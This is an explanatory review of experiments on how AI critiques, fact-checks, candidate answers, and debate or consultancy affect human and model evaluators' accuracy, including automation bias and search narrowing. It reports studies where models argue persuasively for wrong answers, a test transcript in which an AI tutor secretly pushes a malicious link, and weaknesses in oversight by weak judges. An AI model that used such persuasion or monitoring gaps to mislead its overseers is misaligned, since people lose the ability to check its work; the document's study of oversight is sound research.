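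| Supplied review | Planted issues in the final review (median) | All issues reported (mean) | Kept from the supplied review (mean) | Added by the developer (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 7.7 | – | 7.7 |
| From GPT-4 | 50% | 11.8 | 7.1 of 8.8 | 4.7 |
| Complete list | 100% | 9.6 | 4.0 of 4.0 | 5.6 |

GPT-4's reviews contained 42% of the planted issues on average. Developers who received these reviews included 50% in their own, the same as developers who worked alone, so they added hardly any planted issues to the ones GPT-4 gave them. Either GPT-4 mentioned only issues that the developers would have found anyway, or its reviews helped them find some issues but led them to miss others.

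If developers kept 90% of the planted issues that GPT-4 mentioned, they caught only about 21% of the ones it omitted, according to a rough calculation that mixes medians and means. The first explanation, with no narrowing at all, would require unaided developers to have also caught about 90% of the issues GPT-4 mentioned and 21% of those it omitted. That could be true if GPT-4 found only the obvious issues, but some narrowing seems more likely. Tufano and colleagues do not report how often unaided developers caught the issues GPT-4 missed, a figure that would settle the question for these programs.

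The experiment was also small. According to the paper's statistical model, GPT-4's review could have halved the odds of catching a planted issue, doubled them, or left them unchanged.

The complete list seems to have done less harm. The programs had four planted issues on average, so unaided developers reported about two of them and between five and six other issues. Developers with the complete list also reported between five and six others, so they apparently still looked for issues the list left out, though the count doesn't show whether they found the same ones as the unaided developers. Length may explain the difference, because a developer with four important comments to check has more attention left than one with nearly nine, many of them minor.

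The locations of the comments do suggest that both kinds of review narrowed the developers' search. Unaided developers commented on 484 different lines of code in total, compared with 407 for those given the complete list and 371 for those given GPT-4's reviews. Developers who received a review tended to stay near the lines it mentioned.

Reviewers given GPT-4's reviews reported more issues in total, but two outside developers rated the additional issues as less severe than the planted ones. These reviewers were not faster or more confident. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing an automated review only after the human reviewer has submitted their own, the same order that linear sequential unmasking requires of fingerprint examiners.

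### Code reviewers since CriticGPT

CriticGPT examined short answers and could not look at the rest of a project. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes its successor at OpenAI, which can read the whole project and run code. With these abilities, the model caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms.

The priorities have changed too. OpenAI now accepts a somewhat lower catch rate in exchange for fewer false complaints, because developers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. Trębacz and colleagues want each comment to be worth its cost:

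P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose a correct comment saves a developer an hour, checking any comment takes five minutes, and a false one wastes another ten. A comment is then worth making if it has more than about a 21% chance of being correct. But this calculation treats each comment separately and leaves out any effect on the search for other errors. If a correct comment makes the developer miss a different bug and lose an hour to it, the comment saves no time overall.

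Developers changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments, so they evidently found many of them useful, though a change does not prove that the comment was right. Trębacz and colleagues also report that fewer accepted changes needed bug fixes later. This is encouraging evidence about the whole process, but there was no control group to isolate the reviewer's effect.

They call over-reliance a serious risk, because teams could treat a review without comments as a guarantee that the code is safe.

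A developer interviewed for *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) described people who receive so many false complaints that they start ignoring the feedback and miss the real issues. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites an industrial study of 4,335 pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) in which developers acted on many of the automated comments but complained that others were faulty or irrelevant. The pull requests also took longer to close on average.

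An AI reviewer can make mostly correct comments and still miss most of the concerns that people raise. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) examined reviews of the instruction files that tell AI coding agents how to work on a project. The researchers gave three AI reviewers the full project and the same changes that people had reviewed. The best reviewer raised 3.9% of the 1,912 concerns that the people had raised, and all three together raised 6.9%. The AI reviewers concentrated on problems such as formatting and broken references, while people more often noticed that something was missing, untrue or out of date.

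These figures leave out valid concerns that only the AI raised, so they are not the AI's overall catch rate. But they show how much a human reviewer could miss by following the AI's list. In the break-even example, a critique that covered only 3.9% of the errors would do more harm than good if the accountant's catch rate for the other errors fell from 50% to below about 48.4%.

AI reviewers also phrase their comments differently from people. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), 87.7% of AI comments on human-written code named a weakness and proposed a fix without asking a question, compared with 31.3% of human comments. People more often asked for clarification. A question can direct attention without suggesting the answer, as the referring doctors' question about neck arteries did, whereas stating a weakness and a fix encourages the reader to accept both.

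Some developers instead use a model to show reviewers where to look. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) describes Spotlight, which marks the parts of a code change that most need scrutiny and ranks them by severity. The researchers scored Spotlight against issues that human reviewers had already raised. The score measures how well it finds those issues, but not whether people who use it overlook problems in the unmarked code.

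The same gap affects data for evaluating AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. For the dataset *Counsel* (2026), people checked model judges' critiques, but only for runs in which a judge had reported at least one error. This saved a lot of work, and the data can be used to measure how often the judges' complaints are right, but not how many errors the judges missed in the other runs.

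### Reviews of scientific papers

Reviewers of scientific papers have also started to receive critiques written by models. In a pilot, the AI conference AAAI added an AI review to the human ones, then surveyed authors and committee members. According to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), respondents preferred the AI reviews on six of nine criteria, but judged them more likely than human reviews to overemphasise minor issues and contain technical errors. In addition, 49.4% said the AI review had missed points a human would probably have caught.

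Only 13.8% said the AI review had changed their evaluation of the paper. This could mean that reviewers resisted its influence, or that it contained little they needed to know. Some may also have been influenced without noticing.

A critique is most useful when it covers something the reviewer would not otherwise have checked. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI and human reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. Several praised the AI reviewers for checking the papers' code and finding discrepancies. One thought this was the only way in which the AI had done better than the human reviewers. In such cases, the critique points out errors that an unaided reviewer would probably have missed, so it could be worthwhile even if the reviewer pays somewhat less attention to the rest of the paper.

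Giving every reviewer the same critique could also make their opinions less independent. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated one conference paper with the help of a shared AI critique and gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The paper's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The close agreement may reflect anchoring, the four having the same information, or chance, since there was only one paper and four raters. If the critique caused the agreement, an editor could easily mistake the four ratings for independent opinions.

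In 2026, the machine-learning conference ICML gave authors AI feedback on about 4,500 papers before the submission deadline and hid it from reviewers. Authors could correct mistakes the AI found without its comments affecting the reviewers' search for errors.

Another machine-learning conference, NeurIPS, designed a randomised experiment for its 2026 reviews. Reviewers work without a language model, with a model and little guidance, or with a model and more structured guidance. Senior reviewers then assess the reviews without knowing how each was written. This can show whether the help improves reviews overall. To measure search narrowing, the organisers would also need papers with known errors, including some that the model did not mention.

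## Fact-checkers shown different parts of an AI's work

A critique like CriticGPT's combines a quotation, an argument and a verdict, so experiments with whole critiques can't show which part helps or misleads reviewers. To test the parts separately, Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave nine groups of people different portions of the same AI-written fact-checks, left a tenth group unaided, and compared how well each group judged the same sentences.

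### The sentences and the AI fact-checker

The 1,918 sentences came from answers that Google's Gemini chatbot gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. A typical one, from an answer about why some lakes are green, is "These elements act as fertilizers for algae." Three specially trained raters had labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and their majority label served as the standard.

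The AI fact-checker was a Gemini model that the team had trained to work in five steps:

1. It splits the sentence into separate factual claims.
2. It searches the web for material that supports or contradicts each claim.
3. It selects the most relevant quotations, which a program checks word for word against the search results.
4. It explains how the quotations bear on each claim.
5. It gives a verdict on each claim and on the whole sentence, which counts as accurate only if every claim does.

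For example, for a sentence about strawberries as a source of vitamin C, it quoted one page on how much adults need (40 mg a day) and another on how much strawberries contain (58.8 mg per 100 g).

The AI checked each sentence 50 times. A program discarded the badly formatted attempts, leaving about 33 on average. The most common verdict among these became the AI's answer, and its confidence was the share of remaining attempts that gave that answer. For example, if 20 of 33 attempts ended in "accurate", the AI's confidence in that answer was 61%.

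### Sending the doubtful sentences to people

In the first wave of the study, 475 people hired online rated the sentences without the AI's help, though they could search the web. Individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time and majority votes 80.6%, compared with 87.7% for the AI. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or less, it was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for majority votes.

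Jain and colleagues therefore let people decide those 280 sentences and the AI decide the rest, which raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The gain over the AI alone is small because people decided only about 15% of the sentences and were about 11 points more accurate on them. The measured gain may also be slightly too high, because the researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they used to measure accuracy.

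This division of work also leaves many errors unexamined. Based on the published figures, the AI got about 236 sentences wrong, and only about 111 of these were among the 280 that people rated. The AI judged the other 125 or so confidently, and no person checked them. Even if the raters had made no mistakes, the combined system would have been right only about 93.5% of the time.

### Ten groups and one set of fact-checks

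The second wave tested what to show people when they rate the doubtful sentences. Each person was in only one of ten groups, which had about 72 members each. One group saw only the AI's search results. Another also saw the selected quotations, which Jain and colleagues call evidence. Six groups saw various combinations of evidence with reasoning, the verdict and the confidence score. Another saw two complete fact-checks supporting opposite verdicts.

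The table gives individual raters' accuracy on the 280 sentences for some of the groups.

| What raters saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results | No significant change | No significant change | 68.7% |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | About 45% | 69.8% |
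| Two opposing fact-checks | No significant change | No significant change | 64.9% |

The 45% is calculated from the other two figures in its row. Adding the confidence score to that version gave 84% when the AI was right and also did significant harm when the AI was wrong.

Search results with evidence were the only material that significantly raised accuracy across all 280 sentences. Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict improved more when the AI was right, but did so much worse when it was wrong that their overall accuracy hardly changed. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy was about 19 percentage points lower than the evidence group's, even though both groups saw the same quotations.

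Whether raters do better with the verdict or with evidence alone depends on how often the AI is right. At the rates in the table, the verdict would be better if the AI were right more than about 74% of the time. Jain and colleagues found that some fuller versions beat evidence on sentences where the AI was more confident. But when an AI is that accurate, raters who mostly follow it add little. If it were right 87.7% of the time, as it was on the full set, raters shown the verdict would be right about 81% of the time, less often than if they copied the verdict every time.

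It is less clear which part of the fact-check did the harm. When the AI was wrong, raters did significantly worse if they saw the verdict with its confidence score, even without any reasoning. They also did worse with the verdict alone, and with reasoning but no verdict, but those drops could be due to chance. The confidence score was low for all of these sentences, and the researchers had told raters to read it as the likelihood that the AI was right. Evidently, neither the low scores nor the warnings in the instructions and beside each fact-check were enough to make raters disregard the verdict.

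The case that verdicts do harm is stronger than the case that evidence helps. The harm from the full fact-check was very unlikely to be chance (p < 0.001). The overall gain from evidence had a p-value of 0.023, which is less convincing because nine groups were each compared with the same unaided group. Accuracy with evidence was also not significantly higher than with search results alone, or with evidence, reasoning and verdict together. Evidence did no measurable harm when the AI was wrong, but the standard errors of the other comparisons suggest that the study could have missed a loss of about six points.

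These figures also do not measure the share of errors that raters caught, because Jain and colleagues do not separate cases where the AI passed an inaccurate sentence from cases where it rejected an accurate one. A rater who copied the AI would miss an error in the first case and raise a false alarm in the second. The distinction mattered in the Nottingham mammography experiment, where the AI's misses did more harm than its false alarms.

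### Sound evidence behind a wrong verdict

As Jain and colleagues acknowledge, a wrong verdict can rest on sound quotations, so evidence could help raters even when the AI was wrong. Because the study sorts cases by verdict alone, the raters' 64.0% accuracy on the AI's errors could be an average of two opposite effects. Suppose the evidence was sound for half of these errors and raised accuracy from 61.5% to 75%, but was misleading for the other half and lowered accuracy to 53%. The average would be 64%, and the study would find no over-reliance even though bad quotations had misled many raters. To detect this, researchers would need to grade the evidence separately from the verdict.

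Evidence can still favor the AI's verdict when that verdict is hidden. The researchers took the quotations from a single attempt, chosen from those that reached the AI's majority verdict. If the AI had settled on a wrong answer early in that attempt, it could have selected quotations that supported it. Raters in the evidence group could look through the full search results for what the AI had left out, but the group with only search results took the longest and did no better than the unaided group. Evidence therefore seems to be useful because the AI has selected it, and raters have to trust the AI to select it fairly.

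### Evidence shown beside an answer

An earlier experiment suggested that evidence affects people's judgments differently when it comes with an answer. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people to judge whether claims were true. Each person judged 20 claims, half of them true, that others had written to be hard to verify. Some participants saw ten passages from Wikipedia, some saw a short explanation with a verdict that ChatGPT had written from the same passages, and some saw both.

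| What participants saw | Right when ChatGPT was right | Right when ChatGPT was wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the claim | 61% | 49% | – |
| Passages | 79% | 54% | 2.5 |
| Explanation with verdict | 87% | 35% | 1.0 |
| Both | 87% | 43% | 2.7 |

Across all claims, participants were right 74% of the time with the explanation and 73% with the passages. The harm from wrong explanations doesn't show in these totals because ChatGPT was right about 78% of the time.

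Participants who saw both the passages and the explanation spent slightly longer on each claim than those who saw only the passages, but were right less often when ChatGPT was wrong. Their small advantage over the group that saw only the explanation could be chance, since each group had only 16 people. In both this experiment and Jain and colleagues', adding evidence to a verdict helped less than leaving the verdict out.

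The passages helped in this experiment, whereas raw search results did not measurably help Jain's raters. This is probably because Jain's unaided raters could search the web themselves, while Si's had only the claim and their own knowledge. Evidence may therefore help much less when evaluators can find it on their own.

In almost a fifth of cases, the passages lacked some of the sentences needed to settle the claim, and participants did worse on those claims. Adding a correct explanation did not always help. One participant, who had both the passages and an explanation from ChatGPT, was asked whether the Bee Gees had gone on tour eleven times. The participant found only a couple of tours in the passages but still judged the claim to be true, despite ChatGPT's correct explanation that the evidence did not support it.

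Some participants saw only ChatGPT's explanation and still answered correctly when ChatGPT was wrong. The most common reason was that they noticed the explanation contradicted itself. For example, one explanation called a claim false and then gave facts that supported it. Looking for contradictions helps catch careless reasoning, but it can't expose an explanation that is consistent and wrong.

People may also read less of the evidence when an explanation is available. In an experiment reported in *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 participants saw an AI's verdict on eight claims and its certainty, and could click to open two source documents. Of the participants given no further explanation, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% or 57% of those given one, depending on the type of explanation.

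Reading fewer documents did not clearly make participants more gullible. They accepted the AI's verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% when it was wrong, with no significant difference between the groups. But all the groups saw the verdict, so the experiment can't show whether hiding it would have helped. Participants who didn't accept the verdict also only had to ask for more research, which is easier than explaining what is wrong with the verdict.

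### Raters with more practice

Jain and colleagues got their best combined result from a further round of ratings, in which people saw search results and evidence. The raters' majority votes were right on 84.5% of the 280 doubtful sentences. With the AI deciding the rest, overall accuracy was 91.3%. The AI alone was 87.7% accurate, and accuracy was 89.3% when unaided people decided the doubtful sentences in the first wave.

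The last two points may have little to do with the evidence. This round was open to people who had taken part before, so many of the raters may have had more practice than those in the first wave. A third wave allows a fairer comparison because it collected new ratings with and without evidence from the same pool at the same time. Overall accuracy was 90.3% with unaided raters and 90.5% with raters who saw evidence. This wave had fewer ratings per sentence, which limits how much majority votes can add, but that applied to both conditions.

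By the third wave, unaided raters' individual accuracy on the 280 sentences had risen to 74.1%, from 67.3% in the second wave. Perhaps they had learned to find the same evidence the AI selected, so its selection no longer added anything. Some of the improvement could also have come from weaker raters dropping out, or from practice on other teams' fact-checking tasks.

The full fact-check with its verdict and confidence score now lowered accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74.1% to 70.0% (p = 0.004). The version without the score made no significant difference. In the second wave, raters who saw the verdict without the score had been right 69.8% of the time. The fact-checks differed, but the similar accuracy suggests that practice made people better at judging sentences on their own without making them much better at using a verdict. The verdict would then do more harm because the raters' unaided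 accuracy was higher. Experience reduced automation bias among radiologists, but they had years of training, while these raters had done at most a few more sessions.

Paying raters for accuracy did not solve the problem. A separate test offered to double raters' hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their ratings right. Among raters without AI help, the bonus raised accuracy on sentences the AI got wrong from about 61% to 67%, presumably because they tried harder. But raters who saw the AI's evidence, reasoning and verdict still did significantly worse on those sentences than unaided raters offered the same bonus. Raters offered the bonus who saw only the evidence were right 72.4% of the time overall, compared with 68.9% for unaided raters, but this difference could be due to chance. The aided groups also worked a week later than the unaided group, which makes these comparisons less reliable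 than those within the second wave.

Showing raters evidence without a verdict significantly raised their accuracy in only one of three comparisons, but didn't clearly lower it in any. A developer with unpractised raters has some reason to expect it to improve accuracy. With practised raters, the main reason to prefer it is that it avoids the harm of the full fact-check.

### Top answers on more varied tasks

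Rishub Jain, the first author of the fact-checking study, also led two larger collaborations in 2026 that tested whether people and AI could usefully combine their judgements on other tasks. Both showed people several possible answers, in the hope that alternatives would make them less likely to accept a wrong one, but neither tested showing people evidence without an answer.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) used questions about specialist knowledge, facts and long texts, and transcripts in which an AI assistant might be deceiving its user. GPT-5-mini gave its two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. The researchers tested this help on 122 items where the model's confidence was low.

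| | Unaided | With the model's top two answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the model was right | 43.5% | 60.9% | +17.4 points |
| When the model was wrong | 19.3% | 24.6% | +5.3 points, not significant |

Participants adopted a suggestion 77% of the time when the model was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. Xu and colleagues call this over-reliance, but it does not meet the stricter definition used for the other experiments here, because participants did no worse on average than unaided people when the model was wrong. Unaided people had low accuracy on such hard items, which left little room to do worse, and the second answer was sometimes correct when the first was wrong.

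The suggestions also made people do worse on some items, which the average doesn't show. In the larger set of 191 low-confidence items, Xu and colleagues found 15 where both suggestions were wrong and most unaided people were right, but most people shown the suggestions were wrong. Some of these were tedious problems, such as deeply nested logical expressions, where people could avoid the work by accepting a suggestion. On 18 other items, most people were right even though both suggestions were wrong. Often one suggestion was close to the correct answer, and people could fix it. Because there were only a few people per item, some of these changes would have happened by chance.

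Participants also seemed to anchor on the first suggestion. On some science and reasoning questions, they failed to choose the correct answer when it came second.

Another form of help narrowed attention much more. GPT-5-mini broke each item into smaller questions, answered the ones it was sure of and left the rest to a person. It then combined the answers into a final one. In one transcript, an AI tutor was secretly trying to get a user to click a malicious link. The model wrote ten questions about gardening, the apparent topic, and none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. The majority judgment of unaided people was correct on nine of the test's 17 deception items, but this method got all 17 wrong. It did better on questions that required looking up several separate facts, because a person could check each fact.

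Dividing the work by confidence also improved accuracy much less in Xu and colleagues' study than it had in fact-checking. The combined system was right 69.3% of the time, compared with 68.9% for the AI alone. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of items, so there was little to gain. On the deception transcripts, the AI's confidence distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones no better than chance, so sending people only the low-confidence items would not reliably direct them to the AI's errors.

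In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) ran a larger study with 3,957 items and 416 raters. Raters saw up to three candidate answers, each with a short rationale. The researchers put the answers in random order and hid the model's confidence so that raters would be less likely to defer to its top answer. Majority judgements became 7.3 points more accurate on items the model got right, but accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on items it got wrong. Overall accuracy changed little, from 62.5% to 61.7%.

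Offering alternatives therefore did not protect these raters. When the model's preferred answer was wrong but another candidate was right, only 11% of raters who chose a listed candidate picked the right one on a test of detecting lies by language models, and 16% on a test about which replies people prefer. Rationales for three answers may give a rater more persuasive text to read without any new evidence for choosing between them.

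The fall of 16 points probably isn't an accurate measure of the harm. Shi and colleagues collected data for the conditions in separate studies and could not confirm that they had assigned raters at random. They also classified items by a separate answer from the model, which was not always among the candidates that raters saw. On some factual questions, the model could search the web when it gave that answer but not when it wrote the candidates, so its help was worse than its measured accuracy suggests. Still, the fall is similar to those in the two fact-checking experiments, where raters also started out more accurate than Xu's participants and so had more room to get worse.

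One task in the study also comes close to measuring a catch rate. Raters judged whether detailed plans for a household robot or similar agent were safe. They recognised 89.7% of the unsafe plans unaided, but 81.2% when they saw the candidate answers. With the answers, they also raised fewer false alarms about safe plans. The help seems to have made them more willing to call a plan safe.

Shi and colleagues found much more room for people to correct the AI than Xu and colleagues had. A system that always knew whether to trust the person or the model would have been right 78.0% of the time, compared with 65.3% for the model alone. None of their methods came close to 78.0%. Across 260 set-ups, even with the best rule for each chosen after the fact, the combined system averaged 0.3 points below the better of its two sources. Jain and colleagues' gain from dividing the work depended on the AI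 being less confident when it was likely to be wrong, and many models aren't on many tasks.

Shi and colleagues suggest testing two remedies next: showing people evidence without a verdict, and asking them for a judgement before they see any advice. They recommend trying both on answers that the model gets wrong with high confidence. People never see these errors if they are given only the model's low-confidence answers to check, and the 280 sentences in the main fact-checking experiment included no such errors.

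## Judges given one argument or two opposing arguments

In the last two experiments, each of the model's candidate answers came with a rationale, but nobody argued against them. An opponent with a reason to attack a wrong answer might protect the evaluator better. Researchers test this by comparing consultancy with debate. In consultancy, one adviser argues for an assigned answer, and the judge can often ask questions. The assignments are usually set up so that the adviser defends a wrong answer half the time. In debate, two advisers argue for different answers before the judge chooses.

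*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge in a consultancy. People in that position have few signs that an argument is false. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), language models persuaded people who were unsure of an answer equally well of truths and falsehoods. Falsehoods were less persuasive only to people who were already confident of the correct answer.

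Suppose an adviser defends a company's tax figure and leaves out an invoice that contradicts it. An accountant who hears only this adviser has to suspect that the invoice exists and ask for it. An opposing adviser with the same files has a reason to produce the invoice, which could make the accountant less anchored to the first figure. A claim is also more likely to be true if a motivated opponent doesn't challenge it.

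In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to supervise AI, assuming that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The assumption fails if the judge cannot tell a good refutation from a bad one, because an invented objection is then as persuasive as a real one. Debate may also add little if the judge already knows as much as the debaters.

### Reading questions, 2022 to 2024

The first experiments were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave 194 online workers two-choice questions about science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. The workers had 90 seconds with the story. Some also saw quotations that writers had selected to support each answer, and others saw the quotations and a written argument for each answer. On about half the questions, those where both hurried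 and careful readers had found the wrong answer tempting, accuracy was 68.0% with the story alone, 73.3% with quotations and 71.7% with quotations and arguments. As in the fact-checking experiments, selected evidence seemed to help and the arguments added nothing.

These arguments did not respond to each other, so *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) added counter-arguments. Sixteen judges had up to five minutes for each judgement, again with access to the story. They answered 74.8% of questions correctly with quotations alone and 72.2% when they had also read both rounds of argument, a difference that could be due to chance. Neither experiment included a consultancy.

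In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), judges could not read the story and saw only the advisers' arguments and short verified quotations. The advisers were people, many of them from a university debating team. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. When the consultant argued for the wrong answer, judges were right only 60% of the time, which implies about 88% when the consultant argued for the right one.

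In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong judgement, the judge had failed to get key evidence from a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the opponent can supply that evidence. However, the team added consultancy months after the debates had begun, and the participants changed over that time, so the comparison is less reliable than a randomised one.

When GPT-4 replaced the human advisers, debate had no advantage. Judges were right 87% of the time when GPT-4 argued for the wrong answer and 74% when it argued for the right one. Its arguments for wrong answers were so clumsy that they revealed the right one. One-sided advice may therefore look safe only because the adviser is not yet good at misleading judges.

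*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used stronger advisers. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 drafts of each argument, and another model call picked the most persuasive one. The human and model judges again could not see the story.

| Judges and advisers | No help | One adviser | Two opposing advisers | One adviser arguing for the wrong answer |
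|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues: people advised by people | About 50% | 74% | 84% | 60% |
| Michael and colleagues: people advised by GPT-4 | About 50% | 80% | 78% | 87% |
| Khan and colleagues: people advised by GPT-4-Turbo | 60% | 78% | 88% | 56% to 78% |
| Khan and colleagues: models advised by GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% | About 14% |

The "about 50%" reflects the judges' starting estimates, because Michael and colleagues had no separate unaided group. The last two figures in the right-hand column are calculations. Khan's human judges were right 78% of the time overall and did worse with wrong consultants, so their accuracy with those consultants must be between 56% and 78%. For the model judges, Julian Michael says in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* that the judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time. With an overall accuracy of 54%, that implies the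 judge was right about 94% of the time when the consultant was right and 14% of the time when the consultant was wrong, which makes it almost useless for catching a consultant's errors.

More persuasive advisers made judges more accurate in debates, where two advisers argue for opposing answers, and less accurate in consultancies, where the judge hears only one adviser. In a debate, a more persuasive adviser arguing for the wrong answer also faces a more persuasive opponent, while in a consultancy no one argues against them.

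Khan and colleagues also varied what the advisers could show. Model judges did best when the advisers supplied only quotations, worse when they added arguments, and worst with arguments alone, so the advisers' own words helped the wrong side more than the right one. This supports showing evidence without a rationale. Using two opponents may also help with a problem in the fact-checking study, where raters had to trust one AI to choose its quotations fairly, because each opponent can choose quotations that the other has reason to leave out.

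### A second case or a rebuttal

A debate gives the judge a second case and lets each side answer the other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) separates the effects of these two features with "double consultancy", in which the judge reads two one-sided cases that do not respond to each other.

| Model judge's accuracy | Easier questions | Harder questions |
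|---|---|---|
| One consultant | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Two independent consultants | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Hearing a second case accounted for nearly all of the gain on easier questions and more than half on harder ones. One-turn debates worked as well as two-turn debates. A developer who can't run a full debate could therefore get much of its benefit by asking for the best case for each answer, at least when the judge cannot read the source.

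### Judges who see everything the advisers see

Judges gained nothing from the arguments in Parrish's study, where they could consult the story, but gained a lot in Michael's and Khan's, where they could not. This suggests that debate helped mainly by showing judges evidence they couldn't otherwise see. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea on nine kinds of task, with 128 questions each, using language models as both advisers and judges.

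Judges did better with debate (two opposing arguments) than with consultancy (one argument) on every task. When judges could not see the source article, they also did better with debate than with no help, but not as well as judges who read the article. In mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge and advisers had the same information, debate had little or no advantage over the judge answering alone. This fits the fact-checking result, where two opposing fact-checks did not help raters who could search the web themselves.

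Consultancy is also an easy method to beat, because the experimenters assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time. If human consultants like those in Michael's experiment were right 90% of the time, and judges trusted them no more than before, the judges would be right about 85% of the time (0.9 × 88% + 0.1 × 60%), slightly more often than in the debates. They would still accept 40% of the consultants' errors.

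In *Open consultancy*, Fabien Roger proposes a fairer comparison, in which the advising model chooses which answer to defend. Kenton and colleagues tried this and found that judges were equally convinced whether the model had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. Adding an opponent made judges slightly less accurate when the model had chosen correctly but much more accurate when it had chosen wrongly, which is a net benefit for an evaluator looking for errors.

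### Judges who already have an opinion

Judges in the reading experiments had no reason to favour either answer at the start. Later experiments used topics on which people already held views, so they come closer to testing whether opposing arguments can reduce anchoring on an initial view.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 before and after hearing from AI advisers. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. Debate helped sceptics, the judges who most needed correcting, less than it helped judges with mainstream beliefs. It raised accuracy by 4.7 points among sceptics and by up to 15.2 points among mainstream judges, according to the abstract of the published version, which also covers claims about climate change.

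*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used a much stronger adviser, Claude Opus 4.5, and ten little-known scientific and technological subjects. About half the judges started with a false general belief about their subject, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed. Debate raised people's accuracy on specific questions from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it at about 50%.

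The gain is less impressive than it looks, because the debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing. The percentages imply that this group had about 92 judges, too few to show that 57.6% is better than guessing. When the researchers added judges from another group who had read debates, accuracy was 61.3%, a result that is harder to attribute to chance. Even so, people working with one of the strongest models of its time got nearly four in ten questions wrong after reading both sides.

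Debate helped some model judges and harmed others. With no belief planted in advance, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which could be chance. A small open model, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

The researchers also planted true or false beliefs in the judges' instructions. Claude Sonnet 4 followed these beliefs closely, and debate made it follow them slightly more:

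| Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True belief planted | 91% | 93% | 92% | 75% |
| False belief planted | 13% | 8% | 11% | 21% |

In a debate, a judge looking for confirmation can always find an argument for what it already believes. A single adviser who disagrees with the judge doesn't provide one, which may be why consultancy moved this judge more in both directions. The pattern was not universal, since debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2% when it started with a false belief. An instruction to hold a belief may also affect a model differently from a conclusion it has reached itself. Still, hearing opposing arguments does not automatically remove the influence of a judge's earlier belief.

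### Critics of code and logic puzzles

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, returned to tasks where the judge can see everything. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argued for it. In the debate version, a critic also said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct.

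The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which averages a score for recognising correct solutions and one for recognising incorrect solutions, so a judge cannot do well by approving everything. The critic raised the score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5. In those pairings, the rate at which judges approved wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while they rejected correct ones about as often as before, so they had become better at telling the two apart.

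In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. These judges also stopped checking for themselves. In a sample of correct verdicts, one judge, gpt-oss-20B, worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. It summarised the critic's opinion instead. Because the weak critics and the lack of checking occurred in the same two pairings, the experiment cannot show whether a better critic would have been enough or whether the judge also had to check the critic's claims.

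Even in the successful pairings, judges who saw the critic scored within three points of the critic's own verdicts, so a developer who trusted the critic could apparently have used those verdicts directly. The judge's checks would matter more if the critic were trying to mislead, but this critic had no assigned side and could agree with the proposer. In the online discussion *When does debate help a weak judge*, a reader objected that this was not adversarial debate, and the researchers agreed.

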